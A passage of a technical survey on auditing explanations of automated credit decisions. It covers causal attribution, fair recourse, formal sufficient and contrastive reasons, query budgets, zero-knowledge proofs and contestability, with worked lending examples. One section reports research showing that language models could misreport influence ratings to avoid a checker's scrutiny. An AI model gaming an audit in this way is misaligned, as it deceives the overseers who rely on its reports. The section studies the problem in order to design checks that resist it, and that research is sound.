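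The calculation also assumes monotonicity: moving from the worse value to the better one never turns an approval into a refusal. The lender's formula satisfies this for postcodes. A system that favours self-employed people over 40 and penalises younger ones would violate it for self-employment. Without monotonicity, LEWIS can only give a range, which for the combined score of the lender's postcodes would be 10% to 40%.

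Unlike changing a value on an application form, LEWIS can measure the influence of attributes that the system never receives. Galhotra and colleagues mention an online shop that set prices by customers' distance from competing stores. The shop didn't use income, but people on lower incomes tended to live further away and paid more.

For the same reason, a high score for an attribute doesn't prove that the system uses it. If living in a listed postcode lowered people's incomes, LEWIS could give postcodes a high score even if the lender considered income and ignored postcodes. LEWIS is therefore better for estimating how a person's circumstances affect their chances than for finding out what the lender's rule does. Those estimates are useful only if the auditor trusts the causal diagram.

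### When recourse is fair

Even if two groups have equal approval rates, people refused in one may find it harder to get a different answer than those refused in the other. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests that other researchers developed for auditing. Both start from a list of possible changes.

Equal effectiveness requires a similar share of people in each group to be able to reverse their decisions. In one version, each person can pick any change from the list that works for them. In another, everyone in a group makes the same change, the one that reverses the most decisions for that group. Equal choice of recourse requires each group to have the same number of changes that work for at least a set share of its members.

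Suppose the list for the nine applicants contains debt cuts of 5,000 and 10,000 euros. The larger cut works for all four people in unlisted postcodes and four of the five in listed ones. Ezzeddine and colleagues allow a gap in effectiveness of up to 10 percentage points, so the lender fails that test with a gap of 20 points (100% against 80%). They also count a change as useful to a group only if it works for at least 60% of its members. The unlisted postcodes have two useful changes and the listed ones have one, so the lender fails the second test too.

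Both tests depend heavily on the list of changes. If it contained only a cut of 11,667 euros, that cut would work for everyone and the lender would pass both tests, even though people in listed postcodes need to pay off 3,417 euros more on average than people elsewhere. An auditor should therefore also compare the smallest change each person needs.

Ezzeddine and colleagues use these tests to generate explanations. They train software to find changes that work equally well for both groups. This could give applicants fairer advice, but the explanations are weaker evidence about the model, because the software is trained to reduce the differences an auditor would look for. The researchers recognise that fair-looking explanations could be used to disguise an unfair model, and they apply their method only to models trained to be fair.

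### Equal outcomes for different reasons

A lender could also approve similar applicants from two groups for different reasons, for instance by judging men mainly on their credit scores and women mainly on their employment history. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, argue that US law prohibits this even when approval rates are equal, and that ordinary fairness tests can't detect it.

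To look for it, they match each person with someone from the other group who has similar finances and the same actual outcome, such as repaying a loan. They calculate a feature attribution for each person, using the model's internals and the same baseline, and compare how the two attributions divide credit among the features. Their score runs from 0, for identical proportions, to 1, for exactly opposite ones.

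Using the same baseline for both people prevents a false alarm. Suppose one person earns 60,000 dollars and their match earns 62,000. If each income is compared with the average for that person's group, 50,000 and 55,000 respectively, the incomes would seem to contribute in the ratio 10 to 7, even if the model treated income identically for both. With a shared baseline of 50,000, the ratio is 10 to 12, which reflects the real difference in income.

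On German credit data, three established methods for making models fairer left about 90% of people with the same prediction as their match but different reasoning. The figure was 68% for a model trained with no fairness requirement and 17% for one trained to keep its reasoning consistent. This suggests that equalising outcomes can make reasoning less consistent. However, two of the three fairness methods produced models that were little better than guessing at telling good borrowers from bad, so their explanations may not be very informative about a usable credit model.

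The score can also be high when a system treats everyone identically. Suppose a man earns 46,000 euros and owes 10,000, a woman earns 45,000 and owes 9,000, and both live in unlisted postcodes. If each is compared with someone who earns 45,000 and owes 10,000 in an unlisted postcode, his attribution is entirely due to income and hers is entirely due to debt. Their score would be about 0.71, although Alice's lender applies the same formula to both and doesn't know their sex. Popoola and Sheppard accept that imperfect matches can produce some difference, but these two people differ by only 1,000 euros in income and 1,000 in debt.

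If the system receives the attribute in question, an auditor with query access doesn't need to match people. She could submit Alice's application with a listed and an unlisted postcode, then add 1,000 euros of debt to both copies and see how far each score falls. Both would fall by 0.3 points, which would be evidence that the lender treats debt the same way in both places, even though it takes 2 points off for a listed postcode.

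## Guarantees and computing costs of the four kinds

The methods described so far mostly produce estimates, but an auditor with a copy of the model can sometimes prove that an explanation holds. Computer scientists have defined all four kinds of explanation precisely enough for such proofs, and have worked out which kinds a computer can find in a reasonable time.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

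Let f(x) be the system's output for an input x, and let S be a set of features. The expression f(x_S; z_rest) means the output for an input that takes its values for the features in S from x and all its other values from a second input, z. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, use these definitions:

- **Local sufficient reason:** keeping the features in S fixed guarantees this person's outcome. For every z, f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x).
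- **Local contrastive reason:** changing only the features in S can change this person's outcome. For some z, f(z_S; x_rest) ≠ f(x).
- **Global sufficient reason:** S is a local sufficient reason for everyone. For every x and every z, f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x).
- **Global contrastive reason:** S is a local contrastive reason for everyone. For every x there is some z such that f(z_S; x_rest) ≠ f(x).

A reason is minimal if it stops being a reason when we remove any of its features.

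Suppose a second lender records only whether an applicant has a job (a), a guarantor (b) and savings (c). It approves an applicant if a and (b or c) is true. Erin has a job but no guarantor or savings, so the lender refuses her.

| Kind of reason | Minimal reasons | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Local sufficient | {b, c} | Without a guarantor or savings, Erin gets a refusal whether or not she has a job |
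| Local contrastive | {b} and {c} | Either a guarantor or savings would get her the loan |
| Global sufficient | {a, b, c} | Each feature makes the difference for some applicant |
| Global contrastive | {a, b} and {a, c} | Changing a job and one other feature can reverse anyone's outcome |

The global sufficient reason includes everything the lender records, so it reveals very little about how the lender decides. Bassan and colleagues prove that a system has only one minimal global sufficient reason, which contains every feature that could change at least one decision by itself. If the fax number changed the decision for only one combination of answers in a million, it would still be included.

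This makes the strict definition a poor summary, but it works well for testing whether decisions depend on a forbidden feature. If sex is not on the list, changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision, although the lender could still use a proxy for it.

Strict local reasons can be long too. Alice's only minimal sufficient reason contains her income, debt and postcode, because a change to any one of them could have got her the loan.

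### How each kind of reason determines the other

If a set of features guarantees Erin's refusal, nobody can reverse the refusal by changing only the other features. A sufficient reason must therefore share at least one feature with every contrastive reason. A hitting set is a set that overlaps with every set on a list. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that a person's minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of their minimal contrastive reasons, and vice versa. Erin's contrastive reasons are {b} and {c}, and the smallest set that overlaps with both is {b, c}.

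An auditor with a complete list of the minimal sufficient reasons for a decision can therefore calculate all the minimal contrastive reasons, and vice versa. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature appears in some minimal sufficient reason if and only if it appears in some minimal contrastive reason. Dan's debt, for example, appears in neither. A company that lists all its reasons for a decision therefore can't hide a feature by choosing one kind over the other.

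Bassan and colleagues extend this duality from individuals to whole systems. A global contrastive reason must overlap with every sufficient reason of every applicant. For the second lender, those sufficient reasons are {a}, {b, c}, {a, b} and {a, c}, so a global contrastive reason must contain a and at least one of b and c. A global sufficient reason must overlap with every contrastive reason of every applicant.

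The local duality applies to the question "why not some other outcome?" but not to a question with a particular foil. If the lender also offered smaller loans, a change that got Erin a small loan would count as a contrastive reason even if she had asked about the full amount. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest answering her question with a program that first lets every feature vary, so that the full loan is possible. It then restores Erin's own values one at a time, skipping any that would rule out the full loan. The features it skips are the answer to her question.

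They also listed every minimal sufficient and contrastive reason for every case in six datasets, using tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees). On German credit data, an applicant had an average of 59 sufficient reasons and 67 contrastive ones. Finding them took about 17 seconds per applicant, and over three minutes in the slowest case. On another lending dataset, there were about two of each, and finding them took a tenth of a second. Contrastive reasons were usually shorter and therefore easier to read, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features across the datasets, compared with 1.9 to 7.5 for sufficient reasons.

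### Allowing some exceptions

A strict reason must hold for every possible input, however unusual. *Unifying Formal Explanations*, a February 2026 paper by Bassan, Huang and Katz, studies versions that need to hold only with a probability of at least δ. Here z is an input drawn at random from a stated population:

- **Local δ-sufficient reason:** Pr(f(z) = f(x), given that z matches x on S) ≥ δ.
- **Local δ-contrastive reason:** Pr(f(z) ≠ f(x), given that z matches x on every feature outside S) ≥ δ.
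- **Global versions:** the average of the same probability over all x in the population is at least δ.

An anchor is a rule of the local sufficient type. For the global sufficient type, the value of S is the probability that two applicants get the same outcome when the first is picked at random and the second is picked from those who match the first on S.

Suppose all eight combinations of a, b and c are equally likely. The second lender refuses five of them and approves three, so two random applicants get the same outcome with a probability of (5/8)² + (3/8)², or about 0.53. If they match on a, either both have jobs or neither does, and the two cases are equally likely. Two applicants without jobs always get the same outcome, because the lender refuses everyone without a job. It approves three-quarters of applicants with jobs, so two of them get the same outcome with a probability of (3/4)²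 + (1/4)² = 0.625. Applicants who match on a therefore get the same outcome with a probability of (1 + 0.625)/2 = 0.8125.

| Features known | Average probability of the same outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| b alone, or c alone | 0.56 |
| b and c | 0.625 |
| a alone | 0.8125 |
| a and b, or a and c | 0.875 |
| All three | 1 |

An auditor who accepts a threshold of 0.8 can report that the lender's decisions depend mostly on whether people have jobs. This is more informative than listing all three features.

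However, the average does not reflect Erin's case. Only a quarter of people with jobs are refused, so knowing that she has a job makes her own outcome harder to predict. The threshold also gives the company some choice over which reason to report. At 0.85, both {a, b} and {a, c} are minimal reasons, so if c were a listed postcode instead of savings, the company could report {a, b} and omit the postcode. *Unifying Formal Explanations* shows that the number of minimal global reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features once we allow exceptions.

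Contrastive reasons need lower thresholds. The probability that randomly replacing the features in S changes the outcome is 1 minus the value of knowing all the other features. For {a, b}, this is 1 − 0.5625, or about 0.44, and even replacing all three features changes the outcome only 47% of the time. A threshold of 1 is equivalent to the strict definition only for sufficient reasons, although the paper describes it as equivalent for contrastive reasons too. For a contrastive reason, a threshold of 1 would require every random replacement to change the outcome, while the strict definition requires only one that does.

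### What is easy and hard to compute

Twenty features have about a million subsets and 40 have about a trillion, so when there are many features, a computer can't find the best explanation by trying every subset. In the table below, "easy" means a method exists whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no such method exists unless P = NP, which would make thousands of other difficult problems easy too. The results are from Bassan and colleagues and apply to models with yes-or-no features, though many also hold for numerical features.

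| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a local sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Check a global sufficient reason | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Find the smallest local sufficient reason | Hard | Easy | Even harder |
| Find the smallest global sufficient reason | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Check whether one feature alone can change this decision | Easy | Easy | Easy |
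| Check whether one feature alone can change any decision | Easy | Hard | Hard |

A global explanation of a tree is easier to find than a local one because a single decision can have very many minimal sufficient reasons. For example, if 21 committee members vote unanimously under majority rule, any 11 of the votes guarantee the result, so there are 352,716 minimal sufficient reasons. The strict global version has only one, which contains all 21 votes.

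For linear models, by contrast, explaining one decision is easier than establishing whether a feature ever matters. To explain a decision, a program can rank the features by how strongly each one supports the outcome, then keep adding them in that order until the remaining features could not reverse it. To establish whether a feature worth one point ever matters, the program must check whether the other features can bring somebody to within a point of the pass mark. This can mean deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total, which is a well-known hard problem. The difficulty would not affect an audit of Alice's lender, which uses only three features.

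For a neural network, proving a sufficient reason means showing that no combination of values for the remaining features can change the prediction. Bassan and colleagues point out that software for proving facts about neural networks could find the smallest global sufficient reason with about one proof per feature, while finding the smallest local one could require exponentially many proofs.

Local contrastive reasons are often easier to find. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can list all of them for a decision tree in a reasonable time. Finding the smallest one is still hard in the worst case for neural networks and tree ensembles, but Ignatiev and colleagues usually needed only seconds to list every reason for the fairly small ensembles they tested.

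### Why averaging helps

A simple way to find a minimal probabilistic reason is to start with all the features and repeatedly remove the one that matters least, until any further removal would lower the probability below δ. With 20 features, this requires checking at most 210 sets. But the method works reliably only if knowing an extra feature never lowers the probability.

Local explanations don't meet this condition. The lender refuses a random applicant with probability 0.625, but an applicant with a job, like Erin, with probability 0.25. This can make the search stop too early. Suppose 20% of applicants tick each of two boxes, independently, and a system accepts forms on which the boxes match. For someone who ticked both, the probability of acceptance is 0.68 if we know neither answer, 0.2 if we know one and 1 if we know both. With a threshold of 0.6, the search can't remove either box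 alone, so it keeps both, even though removing both together would meet the threshold.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that the problem disappears when we average over everyone. If a yes-or-no feature divides a group of applicants into shares P₁ and P₀, with approval rates g₁ and g₀, knowing the feature raises the average for that group by

2 × P₁ × P₀ × (g₁ − g₀)²

This can't be negative, because the difference in approval rates is squared. For jobs at the second lender it is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75², or about 0.28, which is the rise from 0.53 to 0.8125 in the table above. Erin's probability falls, but the other seven applicants' probabilities rise by more in total.

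The search therefore always finds a minimal global reason. The paper shows that it can do so quickly for decision trees if the features are statistically independent, and for any other model, including ensembles and neural networks, if it takes the averages over a fixed dataset. The corresponding local problems remain hard.

A minimal reason can be larger than the smallest one. If a system approves anyone with a job or with both a guarantor and savings, then {guarantor, savings} is a minimal sufficient reason for approving someone who has all three, but {job} is smaller. The paper gives a method for finding global reasons that are close to the smallest size, again using a fixed dataset. It proves that no efficient method can guarantee this for local reasons, even with a dataset of one record.

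### What this means for an auditor

To apply the result for fixed datasets, the auditor needs only the recorded inputs and outputs. For each record, she finds the others that match it on S and counts how many have the same outcome. But, like Rule of Thumb, this method can give importance to a feature the system ignores.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* gives a counterexample that illustrates the problem. Its two features are named "job" and "car" here. Suppose a lender approves all applicants who have a job, and only them. Of the applicants, 30% have a job and a car, 10% have only a job, 20% have only a car, and 40% have neither. Knowing whether applicants own a car raises the average probability from 0.52 to 0.60, even though the lender never considers cars.

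If records are so detailed that no two applicants have exactly the same income, each record matches only itself, and income alone gets a perfect score of 1. An application number would also score 1. The auditor therefore has to group incomes into bands, and the choice of bands could change the explanation.

The contrast between easy global problems and hard local ones is also less clear for ensembles and neural networks, because part of it may come from using two versions of the question. The method for global reasons compares complete records, while the proof that local reasons are hard uses hybrid inputs, which take some values from the applicant and the rest from a record. The result for decision trees does not have this problem, because the two versions agree when features are independent.

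The guarantee about size is fairly weak too. It assumes independent features, which few real datasets have. For contrastive reasons, the result can still exceed the smallest possible size by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of records. With 1,000 records the logarithm is about 7, so where three features would be enough, the reason might have around 20.

### Five types of counterfactual

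Researchers have also asked which explanations are possible regardless of computing power. Amgoud and Cooper list nine axioms, or properties that a method for producing counterfactuals might have. They identify five types of counterfactual by working out which axioms are compatible. They define reasons as sets of values, such as "has savings", rather than sets of features. They also call values "sufficient" if they are enough to *avoid* an outcome, which is almost the opposite of the meaning above.

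| Type | Meaning | Shortest examples for Erin's refusal | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Anyone who lacks these values gets a different outcome | None | No |
| Sceptical necessary | Replacing these values of the applicant's with any others changes the outcome | No guarantor; no savings | No |
| Global sufficient | Anyone who has these values gets a different outcome | A job and a guarantor; a job and savings | Yes |
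| Sceptical sufficient | The same, but using only values the applicant lacks | None | No |
| Credulous sufficient | Giving the applicant these new values changes the outcome if nothing else changes | A guarantor; savings | Yes |

Nearly all existing methods produce the credulous type, which is the weakest. A guarantor would get Erin the loan, but would not get it for someone without a job. Amgoud and Cooper think people would generally prefer necessary reasons when they exist, because one short statement covers many possible changes. They base this on earlier cognitive science research and did not test it on their own five types.

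### Limits on global explanations

Suppose a lender wants to send the same explanation to everyone it refuses. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always find one that consists only of the applicants' own values, unless the explanation can be empty. A method also can't always find one that consists only of values the applicants lack.

The second lender shows why. Some of the people it refuses have jobs and some don't, and the same is true of guarantors and savings, so they have no value in common. A standard letter that said "You have no savings" would be false for someone who had savings but no job. Approvals are easier to explain, because everyone the lender approves has a job.

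These theorems don't rule out every informative global explanation. Global sufficient reasons always exist because they can combine values that an applicant has with values that she lacks. Some are useful, such as the one at Alice's lender, where an income of 40,000 euros and a debt of 10,000 guarantee approval at any postcode. But the proof that they always exist relies on a complete description of any approved applicant counting as one. In a complicated system, the shortest might be nearly that long, and it would be little help to know that the lender approves anyone who shares nearly all of Carol's values.

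Checking either type of global counterfactual is also hard in general, as Amgoud and Cooper show for systems with yes-or-no features and a known formula. They show that a program can quickly check a credulous counterfactual for the same systems. The difficulty of checking the global types is consistent with the result about averages, because these global reasons must hold for every possible applicant without exception.

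## Counting queries and testing supplied explanations

An auditor with only query access can rarely prove anything about a whole system, but she can calculate how many queries she needs for a given level of confidence. Some companies also supply an explanation with each decision, which could save her many queries if it is honest. A dishonest explanation could mislead her, so she needs to know which ones she can check.

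### Testing random pairs

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, worked out how many queries explanations can save. In their protocol, the auditor and the company first agree on a type of explanation. Then:

1. The auditor submits an input of her choice.
2. The company returns the system's output and an explanation of it.
3. The auditor either submits another input or stops and answers yes or no.

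The auditor has to decide whether changing one feature ever changes the output. Yadav and colleagues consider all pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature, such as Alice's application with a listed and an unlisted postcode. If no pair receives different outputs, a good auditor must always answer no. If the share of pairs with different outputs is above some limit ε, she must answer yes with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If the share is above zero but no higher than ε, there is no guarantee about her answer.

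The simplest method is to test random pairs and answer yes if the two outputs differ in any of them. If the outputs differ in a share ε of all pairs, the probability of missing the effect with n random pairs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an effect present in 1% of pairs, 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05, so testing 299 pairs (598 applications) gives a 95% chance of finding it. If the lender's use of postcodes affects 10% of applicants, 29 pairs are enough, but an effect on one applicant in a thousand would require 2,995.

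This method works for any system and needs no explanations. But if the auditor finds no effect in 299 pairs, she can conclude only that it is probably rare among the kinds of applicants she sampled.

### One counterfactual for a linear model

If the system is linear, a single counterfactual can replace all those pairs. Suppose the lender gives every postcode a risk rating instead of listing some postcodes, so zone can take any value, and Alice's zone is 1. The auditor submits Alice's application and asks for the nearest application that the lender would approve, measured by straight-line distance in the lender's units.

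The boundary between refusal and approval is flat, so the shortest route to it meets it at a right angle. Along that route, each feature changes in proportion to its weight in the formula:

change in feature i = weight of i × (points short of the pass mark) / (sum of the squared weights)

Alice is 1.5 points short and the squared weights add up to 4 + 9 + 4 = 17, so each change is about 0.088 times the weight:

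| | Alice | Nearest approval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40,000 euros | 41,765 euros | +1,765 euros |
| Debt | 15,000 euros | 12,353 euros | −2,647 euros |
| Zone | 1 | 0.82 | −0.18 |

If the lender ignored postcodes, the zone's weight would be zero and the zone would have stayed at exactly 1. It changed, so the lender must use postcodes. This test works with any applicant, including Dan, whom the lender would refuse at any postcode.

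The answer also reveals the lender's whole decision rule, because the changes show the relative weights and the counterfactual lies on the boundary, which determines the pass mark. Yadav and colleagues accept that auditing a confidential model raises this kind of concern, and suggest that cryptography might help.

The result doesn't hold for the lender's real formula, in which a postcode is either listed or not. The smallest change that would get Alice approved is 2,308 euros more income and 3,462 euros less debt, a distance of about 0.42. Changing her postcode would move her by 1, so the nearest counterfactual would keep it the same, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the lender ignores postcodes. The auditor could make the same mistake with Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's weighted distance, which led the search to change only Alice's income.

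### Anchors and decision paths

Anchors are rules whose matching inputs nearly always get the same output. In the worst case, they don't reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose an auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above some income, but not what that income is. She submits an income of 60,000 euros and the lender approves it. The anchor "anyone earning 60,000 euros or more gets approval" is true, but she could have worked it out herself. She would have learned something new from an anchor that began at 50,000 euros. For linear models with many features, Yadav and colleagues prove that an honest company can always return anchors that add nothing to what the auditor can work out. She then needs about as many queries as she would to learn the model without any explanations.

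More typical anchors did help in their experiments. The researchers drew a box around each query, took up to 30 points from the box that had the same output as the query, and added them to the auditor's data without counting them as queries. On US census data, anchors let the auditor estimate the model's weights more accurately with less than half as many queries. But these anchors were simulated and had a fixed size, and a company that wanted to reveal little could choose less helpful ones.

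For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of questions that led to the output. The auditor looks in each path for the feature she is testing for, and if it isn't there, she changes an answer to reach a different branch. Yadav and colleagues compared this method with random testing on trees up to 15 questions deep. They tested for the person's sex in the census and credit data, and for the type of wilderness area in the forest data.

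| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit card defaults | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest types | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

Paths require fewer queries only when the tree uses the feature, as all the trees tested here did. To show that a tree never uses it, the auditor has to explore every path, and the census tree has nearly 600. The comparison also favours paths because the auditor stops as soon as the feature appears in one. A tree can branch on someone's sex and then give the same output either way, and random testing would correctly find that sex had no effect.

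### When the system isn't linear

The single-query result assumes that the auditor knows the model is linear, that the company returns the exact nearest counterfactual, and that the company is honest. A real auditor may not be able to rely on any of these.

Without the first assumption, even the exact nearest counterfactual can leave unchanged a feature that the system uses. Suppose the lender subtracts two points for a listed postcode only if the applicant owes more than 30,000 euros. An applicant in a listed postcode who earns 30,000 euros and owes 15,000 scores 1.5. The nearest approval changes only income and debt, because postcode has no effect near this applicant. But someone who earns 70,000 euros and owes 35,000 scores 3.5 in an unlisted postcode and 1.5 in a listed one, so the lender would refuse that person because of the postcode.

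Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, show that this problem is general. They start with all the systems the auditor considers possible and keep those that give the output she has seen. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other cases that the output alone would have allowed. For decision trees that can be as deep as they like, the results are:

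| Explanation | Informative? |
|---|---|
| A counterfactual that may not be the nearest | No |
| The nearest counterfactual | Yes |
| An anchor with exceptions | No |
| An anchor with no exceptions | Yes |
| SHAP values | No |

The nearest counterfactual is informative because it guarantees that everyone closer to the applicant gets the same decision as she did. Any other counterfactual describes only one point, and a complicated system could give any decision at the points around it. But Günther and colleagues point out that practical methods search for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

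The uninformative explanations become informative if the auditor knows that the tree has a limited depth. She could therefore ask the company for both explanations and evidence of how complicated its system is. Without that knowledge, Günther and colleagues prove, any finite number of these explanations is still uninformative.

This standard is very strict because it counts only what an auditor can rule out with certainty. By this standard, she would also learn nothing about new cases from a million recorded decisions. Random testing is still useful because it supports conclusions that are probably true. Günther and colleagues leave it to future research to extend their definition to such conclusions, and they accept that uninformative explanations can help people explore data or debug code.

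### Why small regions defeat checking

A group of rejected applicants might try to check a lender's explanations by pooling the decisions they received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many decisions they would need. It defines a local explanation as a region R around a case and a simple rule g that is supposed to match the system f inside R. For an anchor, R is the set of cases that fit the anchor and g always gives the same output. For LIME, R is a neighbourhood of the case and g is a linear formula.

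The explanation's error is the share of cases in R for which g and f disagree. The group chooses a limit γ, such as 5%, and wants to know what share of the company's explanations have an error of at least γ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use this share of explanations instead of the average error because a few terrible explanations can produce the same average as many mediocre ones.

To estimate the error of one explanation, the group needs other people who fall inside its region. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region the company uses. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the group can succeed with about

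1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

random cases, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors it will tolerate in γ and in the final share. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove a lower bound that grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. With fewer cases than that, every method of checking has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate for some system and set of explanations.

A region that restricts many features may contain too few cases for an estimate. The anchor "income at most 40,000 euros and debt at least 15,000" restricts only two features and covered 200 of the lender's 1,000 past applicants, which is plenty. Suppose instead that a system uses ten independent features, each spread evenly over its range, and that each region spans a tenth of the range of every feature. A region then holds (1/10)¹⁰ of the population, or one case in ten billion. A lender that made 100,000 decisions a year would take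 100,000 years on average to produce one more case inside it.

The company can't always fix this by using larger regions, because the simple rule may then be wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the middle one gets a different output from the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers a tiny share of the population, at most one in 19,683 when there are ten features.

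They conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that a system is trustworthy, and that the only way forward is an auditor with more access. Query access already helps a great deal. An auditor who can submit her own applications can invent applicants inside a region instead of waiting for real ones to turn up. But the company would have to state the region, and SHAP values don't come with one.

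She would also need to know which kinds of applicants are common inside the region. If an anchor fails only for people with unusually large debts, its precision depends on how many such people apply. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) study how to estimate the average output around each case in *Learning Conditional Averages*, which for an anchor means estimating its precision. They show that this can be impossible even for someone who knows the system perfectly, because the averages also depend on the population. Their bounds support Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's negative result, since many small, separate regions again require a lot of data.

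In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a local surrogate agreed with its system better on cases far from the one it was supposed to explain than on cases near it. Most of the sampled cases were far away, so the average agreement was correct but hid how poorly the surrogate did near the case. An auditor who measures agreement should therefore report it at several distances.

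### What a query can confirm

Some supplied explanations are much easier to check than others. Suppose the lender tells Alice that 5,000 euros less debt is the smallest change that would get her approved. The auditor can confirm with one query that this change works. Yadav and colleagues suggest testing whether it is the smallest by sampling applications closer to Alice's. One with 2,400 euros more income and 3,500 euros less debt is closer in the lender's units, and the lender would approve it, so the claim is false. If the auditor had found no closer approval, one might still exist, and random samples could easily miss it when there are many features.

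| Supplied explanation | What queries can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | One query confirms that it reverses the decision | Whether a nearer one exists |
| Strict sufficient reason | One exception disproves it | Whether an exception exists that no query has found |
| Anchor | Random cases that fit the rule give an estimate of its precision | Its precision among real applicants, if the auditor doesn't know who applies |
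| LIME | How often the surrogate agrees with the system, if the company states the region | Whether another region would give a different explanation |
| SHAP values | Whether they add up to the score, if the company states the baseline | Whether the company divided the total correctly |

Checking an anchor can take more queries than auditing without it. Yadav and colleagues use a bound that requires 18,445 queries to estimate an anchor's precision to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, or 738 to estimate it to within five points. They conclude that an auditor who suspects a company of lying about its anchors would do better to ignore the anchors and test random pairs.

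An auditor cannot confirm an attribution with a single query. A lender that wanted to hide its use of postcodes could replace Alice's SHAP values of −1 for income, −1.5 for debt and −1.4 for her postcode with −1.9, −2 and 0, which give the same total. To discover this, the auditor would have to recalculate the values herself, and she would then have no need for the lender's values.

Yadav and colleagues say that querying cannot reveal whether a company is answering every query from a model other than the one it uses. They suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries instead.

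### Choosing which claims to check

An auditor with a limited number of queries might check only the features that the company says are important, in which case a company that never mentions postcodes would never be tested on them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for language models that rate how much each part of their input influenced an answer. A checker replaces one part at a time and penalises the model by the squared difference between its rating and the measured effect.

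Suppose that replacing the postcode changes the decision 30% of the time, and the checker makes three replacements. The measurement is noisy, so even a truthful rating of 0.3 receives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 / 3 = 0.07. A false rating of 0 receives an average penalty of 0.3² + 0.07 = 0.16 if the checker tests it. But a checker that chooses features in proportion to their ratings never tests a feature rated 0, so the false rating receives no penalty and does better than the truthful one.

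Giving the model a bonus for each important feature that it reports and the checker verifies doesn't solve this, because it rewards the model for overrating unimportant features. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping at least part of the budget for checks that don't depend on the ratings. Every feature then has some chance of being checked, and giving truthful ratings is better for the model than rating everything at 0.

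Five commercial language models nearly always chose the strategy with the higher payoff when the researchers spelled out the payoffs. This confirms that the models could follow the incentive, but not that they would work it out themselves in ordinary use. The advice is still sensible for an auditor dealing with a company, because a company has lawyers to work out its incentives. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method, which replaces one part at a time, can miss two parts that matter only in combination.

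### When the parties' interests conflict

Companies can distort the explanations they supply, but they may not need to if they can choose among many. Bordt and colleagues object that a company in a dispute can pick whichever attribution method suits it, and they show that counterfactuals also leave it plenty of choice. On German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of one model's counterfactuals worked for another model that had made the same decision. On breast cancer data, they found it hard to tell the SHAP values of a model that was 96% accurate from those of the same type of model trained on random labels.

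They also argue that the company's explanations are useless to an examiner even if she can check them. She can't tell whether an explanation has anything to do with the system unless she can query the system, and if she can query it, she can test it for discrimination directly, with cases and measures of her own choosing. Seeing the source code and training data would let her run stronger tests, but it wouldn't tell her which of several reasonable explanations was correct.

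This argument is strong when an auditor wants to know whether a lender discriminates, but weaker when the auditor is checking the explanation itself. The EU Court of Justice requires companies to explain the procedure they "actually applied", so someone has to check whether they did, and testing the system for bias doesn't show that. Calling counterfactuals "useless" also goes too far. If a lender admits that a different postcode would have got Alice her loan, the auditor can confirm it with one query instead of searching for such a case among hundreds of pairs. Bordt and colleagues could fairly reply that a lender with something to hide would never volunteer that information.

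Two of XAudit's authors have since worked on a technical answer. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, describe a system that lets a customer check a LIME explanation without seeing the model:

1. The company publishes a commitment, a string of data that ties it to one model without revealing the model.
2. The customer submits an application.
3. The company returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. This proof shows that the company calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model, and reveals nothing else about the model.
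4. The customer's software checks the proof.

The company and the customer both contribute to the random number used to draw LIME's samples, so the company can't keep rerunning the method until it gets an answer it likes. On small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. Larger networks would presumably take longer.

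ExpProof would stop a company from using one model to make decisions and another to explain them. The company could still influence the explanation by choosing LIME over another method and picking convenient settings before it commits to them. The researchers also say that the proof offers no protection if the model is corrupt. They see the proof as one necessary part of a trustworthy explanation, alongside stability and resistance to attack.

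Günther and colleagues' results hold even when the company has the best intentions, which suggests that honesty wouldn't be enough either. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, reach a similar conclusion about people who want to overturn a decision. Suppose Alice learns that the lender approved Bob, who differs from her only in owing 5,000 euros less, and argues that two such similar people should get the same answer. If she is right, the lender made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake might have been approving Bob rather than refusing her.

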